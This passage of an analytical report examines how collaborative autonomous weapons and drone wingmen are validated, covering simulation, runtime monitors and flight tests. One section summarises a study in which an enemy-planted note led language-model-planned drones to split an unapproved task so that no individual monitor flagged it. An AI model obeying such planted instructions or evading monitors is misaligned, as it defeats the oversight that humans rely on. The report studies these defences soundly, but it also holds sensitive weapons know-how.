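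The researchers also changed how they trained the drones' software. In domain randomisation, developers alter the simulated vehicle's properties during training so that the software learns to cope with a range of vehicles. As the researchers reduced this variation from 30% to 10%, the real drones flew better. With no variation, the software performed well in simulation but failed to get the real drone through the gates. The difference between simulated and real scores grew as the variation shrank. A high score in a simulator can therefore be a sign that the software is fitted too closely to that simulator.

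For the four glide weapons, testers might compare predicted and measured rates of message loss. In an invented set of flights, the simulator predicts that 2% of messages will fail at 5 kilometres, 6% at 10 and 20% at 20. The measured figures are 3%, 7% and 38%. An authority could reasonably accredit the radio model up to 10 kilometres over open water. The model is wrong at 20 kilometres, and the flights provide no data for distances between 10 and 20 or for positions behind a ridge. Even if the model agreed well with flights in sea mist and with flights under jamming, that would not validate it for mist and jamming together.

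A simulator can match a network's average message loss without reproducing the runs of consecutive losses that trigger a fault. A weapon that broadcasts twice a second sends 60 messages in 30 seconds. If 10% fail at random, the chance of four failures in a row, enough to trigger the two-second rule, is about 0.5%. If a ridge blocks six messages in a row, the average loss is still 10%, but the rule is certain to trigger. Testers who compared only the averages would approve a simulator with random losses, even though it would almost never produce the fault.

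The choice of flights also matters. In Have Remy, engineers used flight results to bring simulated and real behaviour closer together. This is sensible development, but a simulator adjusted to fit six flights will naturally agree with those six. For a fair test, engineers would write down a prediction before a seventh flight, preferably one flown in somewhat different conditions.

Even a careful comparison can miss rare conditions. If the simulator leaves out something that makes the group fail on one real mission in a hundred, three million simulated missions may all succeed, and 20 live missions flown to check the simulator have an 82% chance of showing nothing wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) acknowledges a related limit. Software trained in simulation with up to 30% variation successfully controlled a real aircraft. The work stopped once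 the software succeeded, and the paper says it would be useful to find out where it breaks down.

### Jamming, deception and the enemy's tactics

Radio interference is hard to simulate because it depends on terrain, antennas and the enemy's equipment, and enemies keep the details of their jammers secret. Engineers can feed recorded interference into a real radio on a bench to test its response to that signal, but they still have to assume how strong the signal will be over the target and when the enemy will switch it on. Live jamming would provide better data, but testers have to limit it where it could affect civil aircraft and telephones.

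In most simulators, every object has a true label, so a program can easily send the weapons a message that reads "missile launcher" or "decoy". Weapons that receive this message don't have to tell the two apart, which is the judgement an enemy would attack. To test deception, the simulator has to produce images or radar returns that fool a seeker in the same way a real decoy would, and engineers can check this only against decoys they have obtained or built. LVC tests that send targets as coordinates cannot test deception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, noted that even the X-62A lacked real sensors, contested environments and opponents who did not cooperate. The infrared flights addressed the lack of real sensors.

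The opponent's behaviour is the hardest thing to validate. Unlike a drag coefficient, it cannot be measured in advance, because an enemy commander may change tactics after studying the wreckage of this year's weapons. One response is to train software to play the enemy, as DARPA did with simulated AI opponents in the December 2022 flights. Such opponents may find tactics that no designer considered, but they can use only the actions the simulator includes. If the simulator has no jammers, for example, they cannot learn to jam the data link.

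These limits bear on an argument that Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, made at a roundtable in July 2026. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports his view that simulations show large gains from collaborative combat aircraft, and that simulations and exercises are the way to build operators' trust in the aircraft. His argument has considerable merit, because a pilot can meet more situations in a month of simulated missions than in years of flying, and Kendall did not propose simulation alone.

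The size of the gains, however, depends on the opponent. Suppose the four weapons destroy an average of 3.6 of their 4 targets against an enemy who does not jam the data link, and 2.0 against one who does. A crewed attack destroys 2.5 in both cases. A simulator without jamming shows a gain of 44%. If the enemy jams more than about 69% of missions, the gain disappears, and an enemy who has noticed that jamming works will presumably jam every mission.

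In 2023, Kendall said of DARPA's comparison of crewed and uncrewed fighters that the AI won routinely "with the way they structured the test", as DefenseScoop reported. A test's structure can greatly affect its result. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that, according to Hefron, the simulations in which AI beat human pilots had no rule to stop it from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. The team added such rules shortly before live flights.

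Kendall's simulations still have some value despite this objection, which applies much more to good results than to bad ones. If the four weapons fail against a simulated enemy who is slower and less inventive than a real one, that is a strong reason not to field them. If they succeed, an authority should ask who designed the enemy, because a success against an independent team that was free to add a jammer to the simulator would deserve far more weight than the same score against the builders' own script.

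## Monitors and limits that act during the mission

A real mission may include a situation that testers never simulated, no matter how many missions they ran. Runtime assurance limits what the software can do in that situation. A small monitor runs beside the complex software throughout the flight, and control passes to a simple backup when the vehicle nears a limit.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the method. Auto GCAS, which many fighter pilots have come to trust, predicts whether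 its own recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground, and takes over just before that manoeuvre would be too late. It does not model what the pilot is doing or why.

### Monitor, switch and backup

The main controller can be a pilot, a neural network, or the rule that divides targets among the four glide weapons. The monitor compares the vehicle's state and the controller's latest command with a set of limits, and a switch determines whether the main controller's command or the backup's reaches the control surfaces. The backup is usually simple. In an F-16, for example, Auto GCAS always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a complex controller flies the aircraft and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the range of flight the 747 allowed.

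To show that weapon B cannot leave the permitted area, engineers have to show that B measures its position and speed within a known error, that the monitor triggers in time, that the switch to the backup manoeuvre always works, and that the manoeuvre keeps B inside. None of this depends on how B chose its target, so the builders could replace the target rule with a neural network, or update it every month, without repeating the proof. But the proof covers only the area limit. On the coastal mission, both wrong turns led to permitted targets inside the area, so this monitor would not have triggered.

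Hobbs and colleagues present the method as a source of extra confidence in a system, rather than a substitute for confidence in the main controller. Figures from Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, help explain why. Their monitor runs on separate hardware, between the software that coordinates the swarm and the software that keeps each drone flying. They calculate that the design could meet a limit of one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours, but only if the monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous faults it catches, exceeds 99.91%. A monitor that just met this figure would miss 9 dangerous faults in 10,000. On a simple calculation, the system would then stay within the limit only if the coordinating software produced a dangerous command no more than about once in 9,000 hours.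 To confirm the coverage by trial alone, testers would need to see the monitor catch about 3,300 dangerous commands in a row.

The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance partly as an aid to testing, because testers can try riskier behaviour when a monitor will bring the vehicle back. It also warns that the monitor must itself be verified.

The backup can be hard to verify too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks in flight instead of proving the backup safe in advance. In designs of this kind, the computer accepts a command only if it can find a safe path for the backup to follow afterwards. Otherwise it flies the last path that passed the check. In a case study of groups of F-16s, the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably avoided collisions.

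A filter intervenes more gently than a switch, by making only the smallest change to a command needed to keep the vehicle within its limits. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) describes a simulated filter for cooperating missiles. Each missile follows its normal guidance until another comes too close, then changes course only as much as necessary. If the filter cannot satisfy every limit at once, it relaxes the less critical ones.

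*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights with a filter on the X-62A, a rebuilt F-16. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A pilot doing this is a reasonable stand-in for faulty software, although learned software may fail in ways no pilot would think of.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

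Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. They therefore distinguish permitted states, in which the vehicle has broken no limit, from safe states, in which the backup can still keep it from breaking one. The monitor has to act before the vehicle leaves the safe states.

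Suppose that B, once inside the permitted area, must not fly out again, and that it is heading straight for the northern edge at 250 metres per second. Its backup is a level turn at 3 g, in which the wings produce lift equal to three times B's weight. Part of that lift holds B up, and the rest pulls it round the turn. With v for speed, n for the ratio of lift to weight and g for gravity, the radius is:

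R = v<sup>2</sup> / (g√(n<sup>2</sup> − 1)) = 250<sup>2</sup> / (9.81 × 2.83) ≈ 2,250 m

B stops approaching the edge only after it has turned through 90 degrees, and by then it has moved one turn radius closer. If the monitor, switch and fins take half a second to respond, B covers another 125 m first. The monitor must act about 2.4 km before the edge. If B is flying straight at the edge from 1 km away, it is still inside the area, but a 3 g turn can no longer keep it there.

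The distance also depends on heading. When B approaches the edge at 30 degrees, it has less turning to do and needs only about 360 m. A monitor that kept B 2.4 km from every edge regardless of heading would close off 36% of the permitted area.

The margin also has to allow for errors and wind. Adding the 300 m allowed earlier for navigation and steering, plus a wind of 20 metres per second toward the edge, would increase it to about 3 km. If a damaged wing limits B to 2 g, the turning radius alone grows to 3.7 km. B would then overshoot the edge by about 1.4 km, even in still air, if the monitor acted 2.4 km from the edge.

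Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, or have the monitor repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the vehicle's current position. According to Hobbs and colleagues, simulating in flight copes better with changes, but the predictions become less accurate as they reach further ahead. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that engineers designed using a simplified aircraft model, then tested on a detailed model of the X-62A with a neural network at the controls and another aircraft ahead. Such a test can show whether the simplified model left out something the monitor needed.

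### Choosing only from approved plays

Play calling limits the software before any monitor has to act. Weapons that use it can choose only from the plays in their playbook, so they cannot invent a joint manoeuvre. Before launch, AFRL also loads rules of engagement that define the acceptable options and what a weapon should do if it finds none.

Suppose the playbook for the four glide weapons contains six plays. Testers would try each play and each change from one play to another, for a total of 6 + (6 × 5) = 36 cases. If the planner enables only three plays for a mission, 9 cases remain. If each weapon could instead choose freely among the four targets and the fail-safe location, there would be 625 possible assignments and 390,000 possible changes between them.

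The two-second rule could be one of the plays, called "replace a lost weapon". A planner who knew about the ridges along the coast could disable it. B's three seconds of silence would then change nothing, and the weapons would destroy all four targets. But if the enemy really shot B down, the northern launcher would survive. Disabling a play adapts the weapons to a particular coast without changing the code, provided testers have tried the group without that play.

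Play calling reduces the number of behaviours but not the number of situations in which the weapons use them. Each of the 9 cases still needs tests in different weather, over different terrain and under jamming. Lost messages can also leave the weapons running different plays. With three plays enabled, four weapons can run 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, combinations of plays, and all four run the same play in only three of them. In the other 78, each weapon follows an approved play, but testers may not have tried that combination.

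### Rules that only a group can break

Two vehicles on a collision course may each be flying a permitted path, so they have to exchange data to detect the danger. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* reports outdoor trials in which each drone calculated, every half second, the region it could occupy over the next four seconds and broadcast it. If its region overlapped another drone's, it braked and hovered. When the researchers ordered the drones to a single point, the system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead.

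That record is good, especially since each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. If losses are independent, the chance of losing five messages in a row is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%. The researchers recommend choosing the timing on that basis. This estimate does not apply to jamming, because jamming blocks many messages in a row.

Other group rules come from the mission. Suppose that a clinic stands near the air-defence radar on the coastal mission, so a lawyer has approved only one warhead for the radar. If A and B both attack it, the group breaks that rule, but neither weapon's monitor raises an alarm because each weapon has kept within its own limits by attacking a listed target inside the permitted area.

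Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, built a monitor for rules of this kind. They tested it on a simulated surveillance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle, all unarmed, in which a language model planned each vehicle's tasks. The vehicles needed approval to assemble a full intelligence profile of a certain facility, but an enemy planted a note telling them to divide the work. One collected coordinates, and the others collected pictures, communications data and access routes. Each vehicle stayed within its own limits, but together they broke three mission rules by assembling the unapproved profile, sending more by radio than the group's limit allowed, and entering a sensitive zone without authorisation.

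Each vehicle reports its actions to a mission monitor at a base. The reports carry identifiers, so a gap in the sequence shows that one is missing, and a separate clock at the base shows when a vehicle has gone silent. The monitor checks the reports against rules written in temporal logic and returns "violation", "no violation" or "unknown". A violation established by the available reports stands even if others are missing. If reports are missing and the monitor has found no violation, it returns "unknown".

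The researchers ran the attack without faults, then with one report lost, and then with one vehicle jammed. The table gives the number of violations found out of three.

| Monitor | No fault | Report lost | Vehicle jammed | False all-clears in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on each vehicle, separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ordinary central monitor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Central monitor that tracks missing reports | 3 | 2, and 1 unknown | 1, and 2 unknown | 0 |

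The new and ordinary central monitors both found six of the nine violations. The ordinary monitor wrongly cleared the other three, which the new monitor avoided by tracking missing reports. In 500 randomised missions, the new monitor found every planted violation when all reports arrived. When one relevant report was missing, it never wrongly cleared a mission, while the ordinary monitor always did.

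The monitor took a median of 3.7 milliseconds to produce a verdict from a report, or 42 milliseconds when the link dropped 10% of messages and had to resend them. It took much longer to decide that a vehicle had gone silent. With a two-second limit, it wrongly flagged silence about 2.9 times per mission. With a five-second limit, it raised about 0.5 false flags per mission and detected jamming in about four seconds. With a ten-second limit, it raised no false flags but took about nine seconds to detect jamming. The builders of the four glide weapons faced the same choice between fewer false flags and faster detection when they set their rule at two seconds.

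Kekatos and colleagues caution that these controlled experiments do not measure accuracy in the field. Their claim that missing reports can hide a violation but never create a false one seems too strong. It holds for a simple total, but some of their rules permit an action if someone authorised it. If the authorisation report goes missing, a permitted action could look like a violation.

The design would also need changes to work for the glide weapons, which have no link to a base. At least one weapon would have to run the mission monitor, and the builders would have to decide in advance what a weapon does when the monitor's verdict is "unknown". If B cannot tell whether A is still attacking the radar, it may leave the radar standing by breaking off or put a second warhead near the clinic by continuing.

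Planners can avoid the problem for some rules by dividing a group limit into individual ones before launch. In one scenario from Kekatos and colleagues, four vehicles sent 300 bytes each, which was within their individual limits of 500, but their total of 1,200 exceeded the group limit of 900. Individual limits of 225 bytes would have kept the group within its limit without any coordinating messages. Similarly, the planner could allow only A to attack the radar. A lost message could not then lead to a second strike, but no other weapon could replace A.

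### Nowhere to stop

A small drone can hover and an aircraft with fuel can circle, but a glide weapon will come down within minutes whatever its monitor does, so it may have no safe state for a backup to reach. The usual solution is a fail-safe location, which the bombs in Golden Horde's first drop used, but this works only while the weapon can still get there. If B glides six metres forward for every metre of height it loses, it can travel 18 km from a height of 3,000 m but only 3 km from 500 m. The monitor therefore has to keep checking whether B can reach the location and, if B has no permitted target, send it there in time. A planner could load several such locations, which would let B wait longer. If B cannot reach any of them, the least harmful course may be to continue toward an approved target.

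Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that has separate monitors and responds to the most urgent danger first, so it might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. For a weapon, the planner would have to decide before launch which limit takes priority.

### False positions and false alarms

A monitor depends on accurate measurements. If an enemy sends false GPS signals that shift B's calculated position 3 km south, B could cross the northern edge while its monitor places it well inside the area. If the main controller uses the same receiver, it will make the same error.

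Hobbs and colleagues recommend additional monitors that look for failed, outdated or unreasonable sensor data. B could compare GPS with its inertial sensors, which track its own motion without outside signals. If the inertial position can be wrong by at most 200 m during the mission, B can reject any GPS position more than 200 m from it. A false signal that passes this check can put B's calculated position at most 400 m from its true one, so another 400 m of margin would cover the deception. No comparable margin exists for deciding whether an object is a missile launcher or a lorry. An independent sensor can help if the enemy has not deceived it too. In Kekatos and colleagues' simulation, when vehicles under-reported their radio use, the monitor detected the violation only with data from a separate radio sensor.

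Monitors could lose more missions to false alarms than they save. If each of four weapons has a monitor that runs ten checks a second for five minutes, the monitors make 12,000 checks in total. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, and the errors are independent, about 70% of missions would have at least one false alarm. Requiring three alarms in a row would make independent false alarms extremely rare and delay the response by only 0.2 seconds, or 50 m of flight. It would help less with a faulty GPS reading, which may persist for several seconds and trigger all three alarms.

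The designers of Auto GCAS addressed this problem by ranking "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and started a recovery when they felt it was necessary. Based on the results, the designers do not count an intervention as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before recovery would become impossible.

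For the glide weapons, the right threshold depends on what the backup does. If B turns away from the edge, it loses some height and speed but may still be able to resume its attack, so the monitor can order the turn on fairly weak evidence. B cannot recover from a dive into the sea, so the monitor should require stronger evidence before ordering one, as long as waiting does not put the fail-safe location out of reach.

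## What flight tests have shown

Every monitor depends on figures that engineers have to measure in flight tests, such as how tightly a weapon turns and how often its radio loses a message. These tests also expose mistakes in parts of the system that nobody was worried about, as the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) found when it first dropped its collaborative bombs.

### Golden Horde's bombs

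*AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2021) describes a flight test on 15 December 2020 in which an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs. The bombs made contact by radio, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. Using rules that a planner had loaded, the bombs ranked the jammer below other targets and jointly identified the two highest-priority targets. But an improper software load kept the resulting guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. Without new coordinates, both bombs hit the fail-safe location.

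Both bombs missed, but their data were more useful than a count of hits. The data showed that the radios, the seekers and the joint choice of targets worked, and that the step from decision to steering failed. Steven Stockbridge, the programme's principal investigator, said that the team saw good performance from the collaborative parts and understood why the bombs had missed. His diagnosis seems fair, but it rests on only two bombs. Even if each had picked at random between the two top targets, they would have chosen different ones half the time.

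The collaborative algorithm was not at fault, so simulating more missions with it would not have prevented the failure. If the bombs carried an old or incomplete software load, technicians could have found the error in minutes by comparing the files on board with the approved ones. If the files were correct but a setting was wrong, that comparison would have missed the error, and testers would have needed to send the bombs a simulated target change on the ground and check that the new coordinates reached the navigation system. This end-to-end check catches both kinds of mistake, so it is the better one to require before every drop.

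The wrong load was a common-cause failure that disabled both bombs. It also led to an unplanned trial of the fail-safe location, which both bombs reached. Because their navigation was still working, the result is not evidence that a bomb with a damaged wing or a false GPS position would get there.

On 19 February 2021 an F-16 dropped four bombs at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to Inside Defense, the bombs established communication, identified a new target and assigned themselves to different strikes. *AFRL completes second Golden Horde demonstration, shifts focus to Colosseum* reports that they synchronised their attack and hit several ground targets. The test is good evidence that the team had repaired the December fault, and the clearest public example of a group of real weapons dividing targets in flight. But a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. The accounts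 do not mention anyone cutting the links between the bombs, adding decoys or disabling one of the four in flight.

AFRL planned a third and final drop for that spring. Breaking Defense's *AFRL’s Golden Horde To Test Swarming Munitions In Digital ‘Colosseum’* reports that AFRL cancelled the rest of the live programme as it turned to the Colosseum, its simulated test environment. The cancelled tests included the first flight of a collaborative version of an air-launched decoy, and a larger test that autumn of decoys and bombs together. The larger test would have been valuable for assurance because it would have put two kinds of weapon, with different speeds and jobs, into one group.

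AFRL had also said that it did not intend to field the technology on the Small Diameter Bomb. The drops were therefore research, and no fielding decision depended on them. The published results of the December and February drops cover six bombs.

### Uncrewed fighters, from first flight to first missile

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft have produced a longer record, most of it about one aircraft at a time. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A that October. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reports that General Atomics flies every new aircraft by remote control at first, to collect better data and reduce risk. Anduril planned to have software take off, fly a preplanned route and land, with people supervising from the ground. Remote control makes problems easier to trace because engineers can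 rule out the autonomy software, but Anduril's approach produces evidence about that software sooner.

Mission autonomy software, which makes the tactical choices, came next. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that Collins Aerospace's Sidekick first flew on the YFQ-42A on 12 February 2026, and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A on 24 February. Shield AI said Hivemind completed all the test points needed to show full integration, including handling mission changes in flight. A Collins manager said his company was starting with "aviating and navigating" before moving to tactics. These were sensible first steps, and they showed mainly that the software and the aircraft worked together. An outsider cannot tell how demanding the tests were without the list of test points and the criteria for passing each one.

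On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* attributes the crash to the autopilot, which miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the error in software after a joint review with the Air Force. Its president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault lay in a newly designed autopilot. Flights resumed in May.

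Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* points out that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software. The crash therefore resembles the first Golden Horde drop, where an ordinary part also failed while attention was on the new one. By April, the tactical software had flown for less than two months, on tasks chosen to be easy, so it had had too few chances to fail for anyone to conclude that it is the more reliable part.

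Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash vindicated a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, since testers found the fault over a desert rather than in combat, but finding one fault does not show how many others remain.

The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production on 17 June, about ten weeks after the crash and before anyone had reported a missile firing from either type. It had not yet chosen the mission autonomy software. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) and *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) report six companies competing to supply it, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* lists the two aircraft makers and three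 others. Helfrich, by then a brigadier general, said on 28 September that the choice was "getting close", according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. The later flights came too late to inform the decision to buy the aircraft, but they can still inform the decision to field them.

The first missile firing came in July, when a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) describes the steps that led up to it. Crews first flew the aircraft with inert missiles attached to measure how it handled. They then used a simulated environment to check that operators' commands passed correctly from the aircraft to the weapon. In the live test, an operator made the decision to release the missile.

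Accounts of the firing differ on details that affect what it proved. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, quotes an Air Force spokesperson who described the missile as inert, while New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) calls it live. Bennet (2026), in *Air Force Fires AIM-120 From YFQ-44A in Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program Milestone*, writes that the missile hit the target, but the Air Force's release does not say this. The target was digital, with no physical object in the sky, so any "hit" must be a calculation of where the missile would have passed, and its accuracy depends on the model used.

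New Atlas also reports that Anduril's own software, Lattice, located the target and worked out the intercept course. If so, the firing provides little evidence about Hivemind, which flew on the same type of aircraft in February. The firing did establish that the missile left the aircraft after a person ordered it to, and it gave engineers measurements from a real launch to compare with their models.

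### From one aircraft to several

Flying beside a crewed fighter is easier than teaming with one. In *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, Newdick (2026) reported in September that the aircraft had flown with F-35s while Anduril was still preparing a true demonstration of teaming. That demonstration took place in October, when an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A in flight. The combat tasks were simulated, according to ExecutiveGov.

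The flight most relevant to collaborative weapons took place on 26 October. Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation and had them carry out joint tactics against air targets beyond visual range, according to a Shield AI announcement quoted in Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which summarizes a Defense News report, notes that the announcement did not give the number of aircraft or the models.

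What a group flight test shows depends heavily on how many aircraft flew and how they divided the work. The public description is consistent with either one aircraft giving orders to the rest or each aircraft working out its own part, as the four invented glide weapons do. The first arrangement would have tested a chain of command, while the second would have tested whether the aircraft's separate calculations agreed. Only the second can produce a double assignment like the one in which B and C both attack the northern launcher.

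On 30 November the Air Force announced that a YFQ-42A had also fired an AIM-120, again at a digital target. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, stresses that this missile came from an internal bay, which the YFQ-44A does not have. A bay launch adds risks because the doors have to open and the missile has to drop clear. The firing was therefore a real engineering test, but it provided no further evidence about joint decisions.

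Rogoway mentions similar firings abroad by Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which has launched an AIM-120, and Turkey's Kizilelma, which has shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. A physical target provides stronger evidence than a digital one because the sensors have a real object to detect and the missile can miss it. The MQ-28 has since flown with an American F-15EX fighter at a Pacific exercise (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*).

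The American aircraft had their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida by 3 December. They had only just arrived, so there were no results yet. In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the unit preparing the aircraft for service, had predicted that their part would "be small". He wanted to learn, among other things, whether the radio works properly and whether the button a pilot presses to designate a target works. These are modest questions, but each has a clear yes-or-no answer.

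### What carries over when software moves between aircraft

Both the February flights and the competition for mission software rely on a common interface the Pentagon calls the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). FlightGlobal describes it as a universal standard that lets the Air Force install and update software from several suppliers regardless of the aircraft. For example, mission software might send a command such as "fly to this point at this speed", and each aircraft's own flight software would work out how to move its control surfaces. Neither supplier would need to know how the other's code works.

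Shield AI and Collins both told FlightGlobal that their software can run on either aircraft. Two programs and two aircraft make four pairings, and the February flights covered two of them. Six software suppliers would make twelve pairings. Shield AI (2026) says that separating the software from the airframe allows the Air Force to upgrade software across several aircraft without redesigning the airframe. This is plausible and would be a large practical benefit, but the upgrades could still require new tests.

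Successfully moving a program to a new aircraft shows that the messages have the right format and units, that the program runs fast enough on the new computer, and that the aircraft follows its commands. Engineers can check most of this on a bench. The move does not show that the program's decisions suit the new aircraft. Suppose the program was trained or tuned on an aircraft that can hold a 6 g turn. At 250 metres per second, that aircraft needs about 1.1 km to turn away from a boundary, so the program starts each turn 1.3 km before it. An aircraft limited to 4 g needs about 1.65 km at the same speed, so it would cross the boundary by about 350 metres even if every message crossed the interface correctly.

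Designers can reduce this problem by having each aircraft report its own limits, so that the software calculates the distance instead of assuming it. But the reported limits have to be correct. An aircraft's turning ability depends partly on its weight, and the YFQ-42A crashed because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight.

Groups add a harder problem, because an interface between software and aircraft does not ensure that two suppliers' rules for sharing work are compatible. Suppose B uses the nearest-wins rule and C uses the confirmation rule, under which it attacks only after the other weapon replies that it gives up its claim. C is 8 km from the northern launcher and B is 9 km away, and each receives the other's distance. B's rule leaves the launcher to C because C is nearer, but does not include sending a reply. C waits for that reply until it is too late to attack. Neither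 weapon attacks the launcher, even though no message was lost and either rule would have sent a weapon there if both weapons had used it. A programme that mixes suppliers in one formation therefore needs either a common rule for dividing targets or flights with the actual mixture.

Faster software updates also make flight-test results harder to add up. UA.News reports that Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. This would be an excellent way to correct faults, but strictly, the count of fault-free flights would restart after each update because the earlier flights tested different software.

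### Demonstrations and tests that could have failed

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, in conditions its supporters chose. A test in the stricter sense puts the system in conditions where a faulty version would probably fail, and the people running it define failure beforehand. A successful test may look the same as a demonstration to an observer, since in both the aircraft flies and performs as hoped.

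Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the software in the four glide weapons contains the two-second fault. Over open water, with clear radio contact, the group succeeds 95% of the time whether or not the fault is present, so even a hundred successes there would leave the estimate at 50%. Now suppose testers jam the data link for three seconds, and a group without the fault still succeeds 95% of the time but a group with it succeeds only 5% of the time. One success under jamming would lower the estimate from 50% to 5%.

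Most of the public events could have failed, but usually not in a way that would have revealed a fault in joint decisions.

| Event | What flew | What people decided | What a visible failure would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde, December 2020 | 2 bombs | The rules, before launch | Bombs miss the targets they agreed on (this happened) |
| Golden Horde, February 2021 | 4 bombs | The rules, before launch | Bombs miss, or two attack one target by mistake |
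| Mission software, February 2026 | 1 aircraft at a time | The mission and changes to it | The aircraft does not complete a test point |
| Missile firings, July and November 2026 | 1 aircraft at a time | When to release the missile | The missile does not leave cleanly, or leaves without an order |
| F-22 control, October 2026 | 1 uncrewed aircraft and an F-22 | Broad tactical orders | The aircraft ignores or misreads an order |
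| Formation flight, 26 October 2026 | Several aircraft | Unclear | The aircraft lose formation or break off the tactic |

By this standard, the Golden Horde drops were the best tests of collaboration in the group, although AFRL called them demonstrations. The bombs had to coordinate with one another and then hit real points on the ground, so their failure to do so in December 2020 was easy to see. The missile firings were serious tests of safe release, but they could not have exposed a sensor that confuses a fighter with an airliner, because there were no aircraft for the sensor to identify.

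None of these accounts describes an opponent who was free to choose tactics. The tests generally lacked interference. The GPS jammer in December 2020 was a useful exception, but the bombs were built to detect such jammers, and the jammer's operators were not trying to break up the group. The Navy's December 2025 event used two real drones but simulated intruders. Starting with easy conditions is normal and responsible in flight testing, and is a problem only if people cite the early results as evidence of how the weapons would perform in a war.

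Almost all the results come from AFRL, the Air Force and the companies that sell the aircraft and software, all of which have an interest in the outcome. This does not make the results false. AFRL published the December failure within a month, and General Atomics disclosed the cause of its crash. But when these organisations announce a success, they seldom say how many attempts preceded it. If a company tries a manoeuvre five times with an even chance of success each time, it has a 97% chance of at least one success to announce. A reader who learns only of that success cannot distinguish this company from one whose software works every time.

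A stricter version of the February 2021 drop would not need many more bombs. Before the flight, testers independent of the builders would write down how long they will jam the link and what each of the four bombs should do if it fails. They would keep the jamming times secret from the builders, freeze the software, and publish the result whatever it was. They could also switch off one bomb's radio while leaving the rest of the bomb working. If the bombs then divided their targets correctly, that one drop would be better evidence about their joint decisions than several more flights in clear radio contact.

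## What studies of operators and commanders show

A group of weapons that passed that stricter drop could still kill the wrong people if an officer released it in conditions where it fails, and it would be of little use if no officer dared to release it. A programme therefore also needs evidence about the people who decide when to rely on the weapons.

### Calibrated trust and how to measure it

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Any single decision to rely on the system, or not to, falls into one of four cells:

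| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person relies on it | Good reliance | Misuse: the person accepts an error |
| The person does not rely on it | Disuse: the person gives up a benefit | Good caution |

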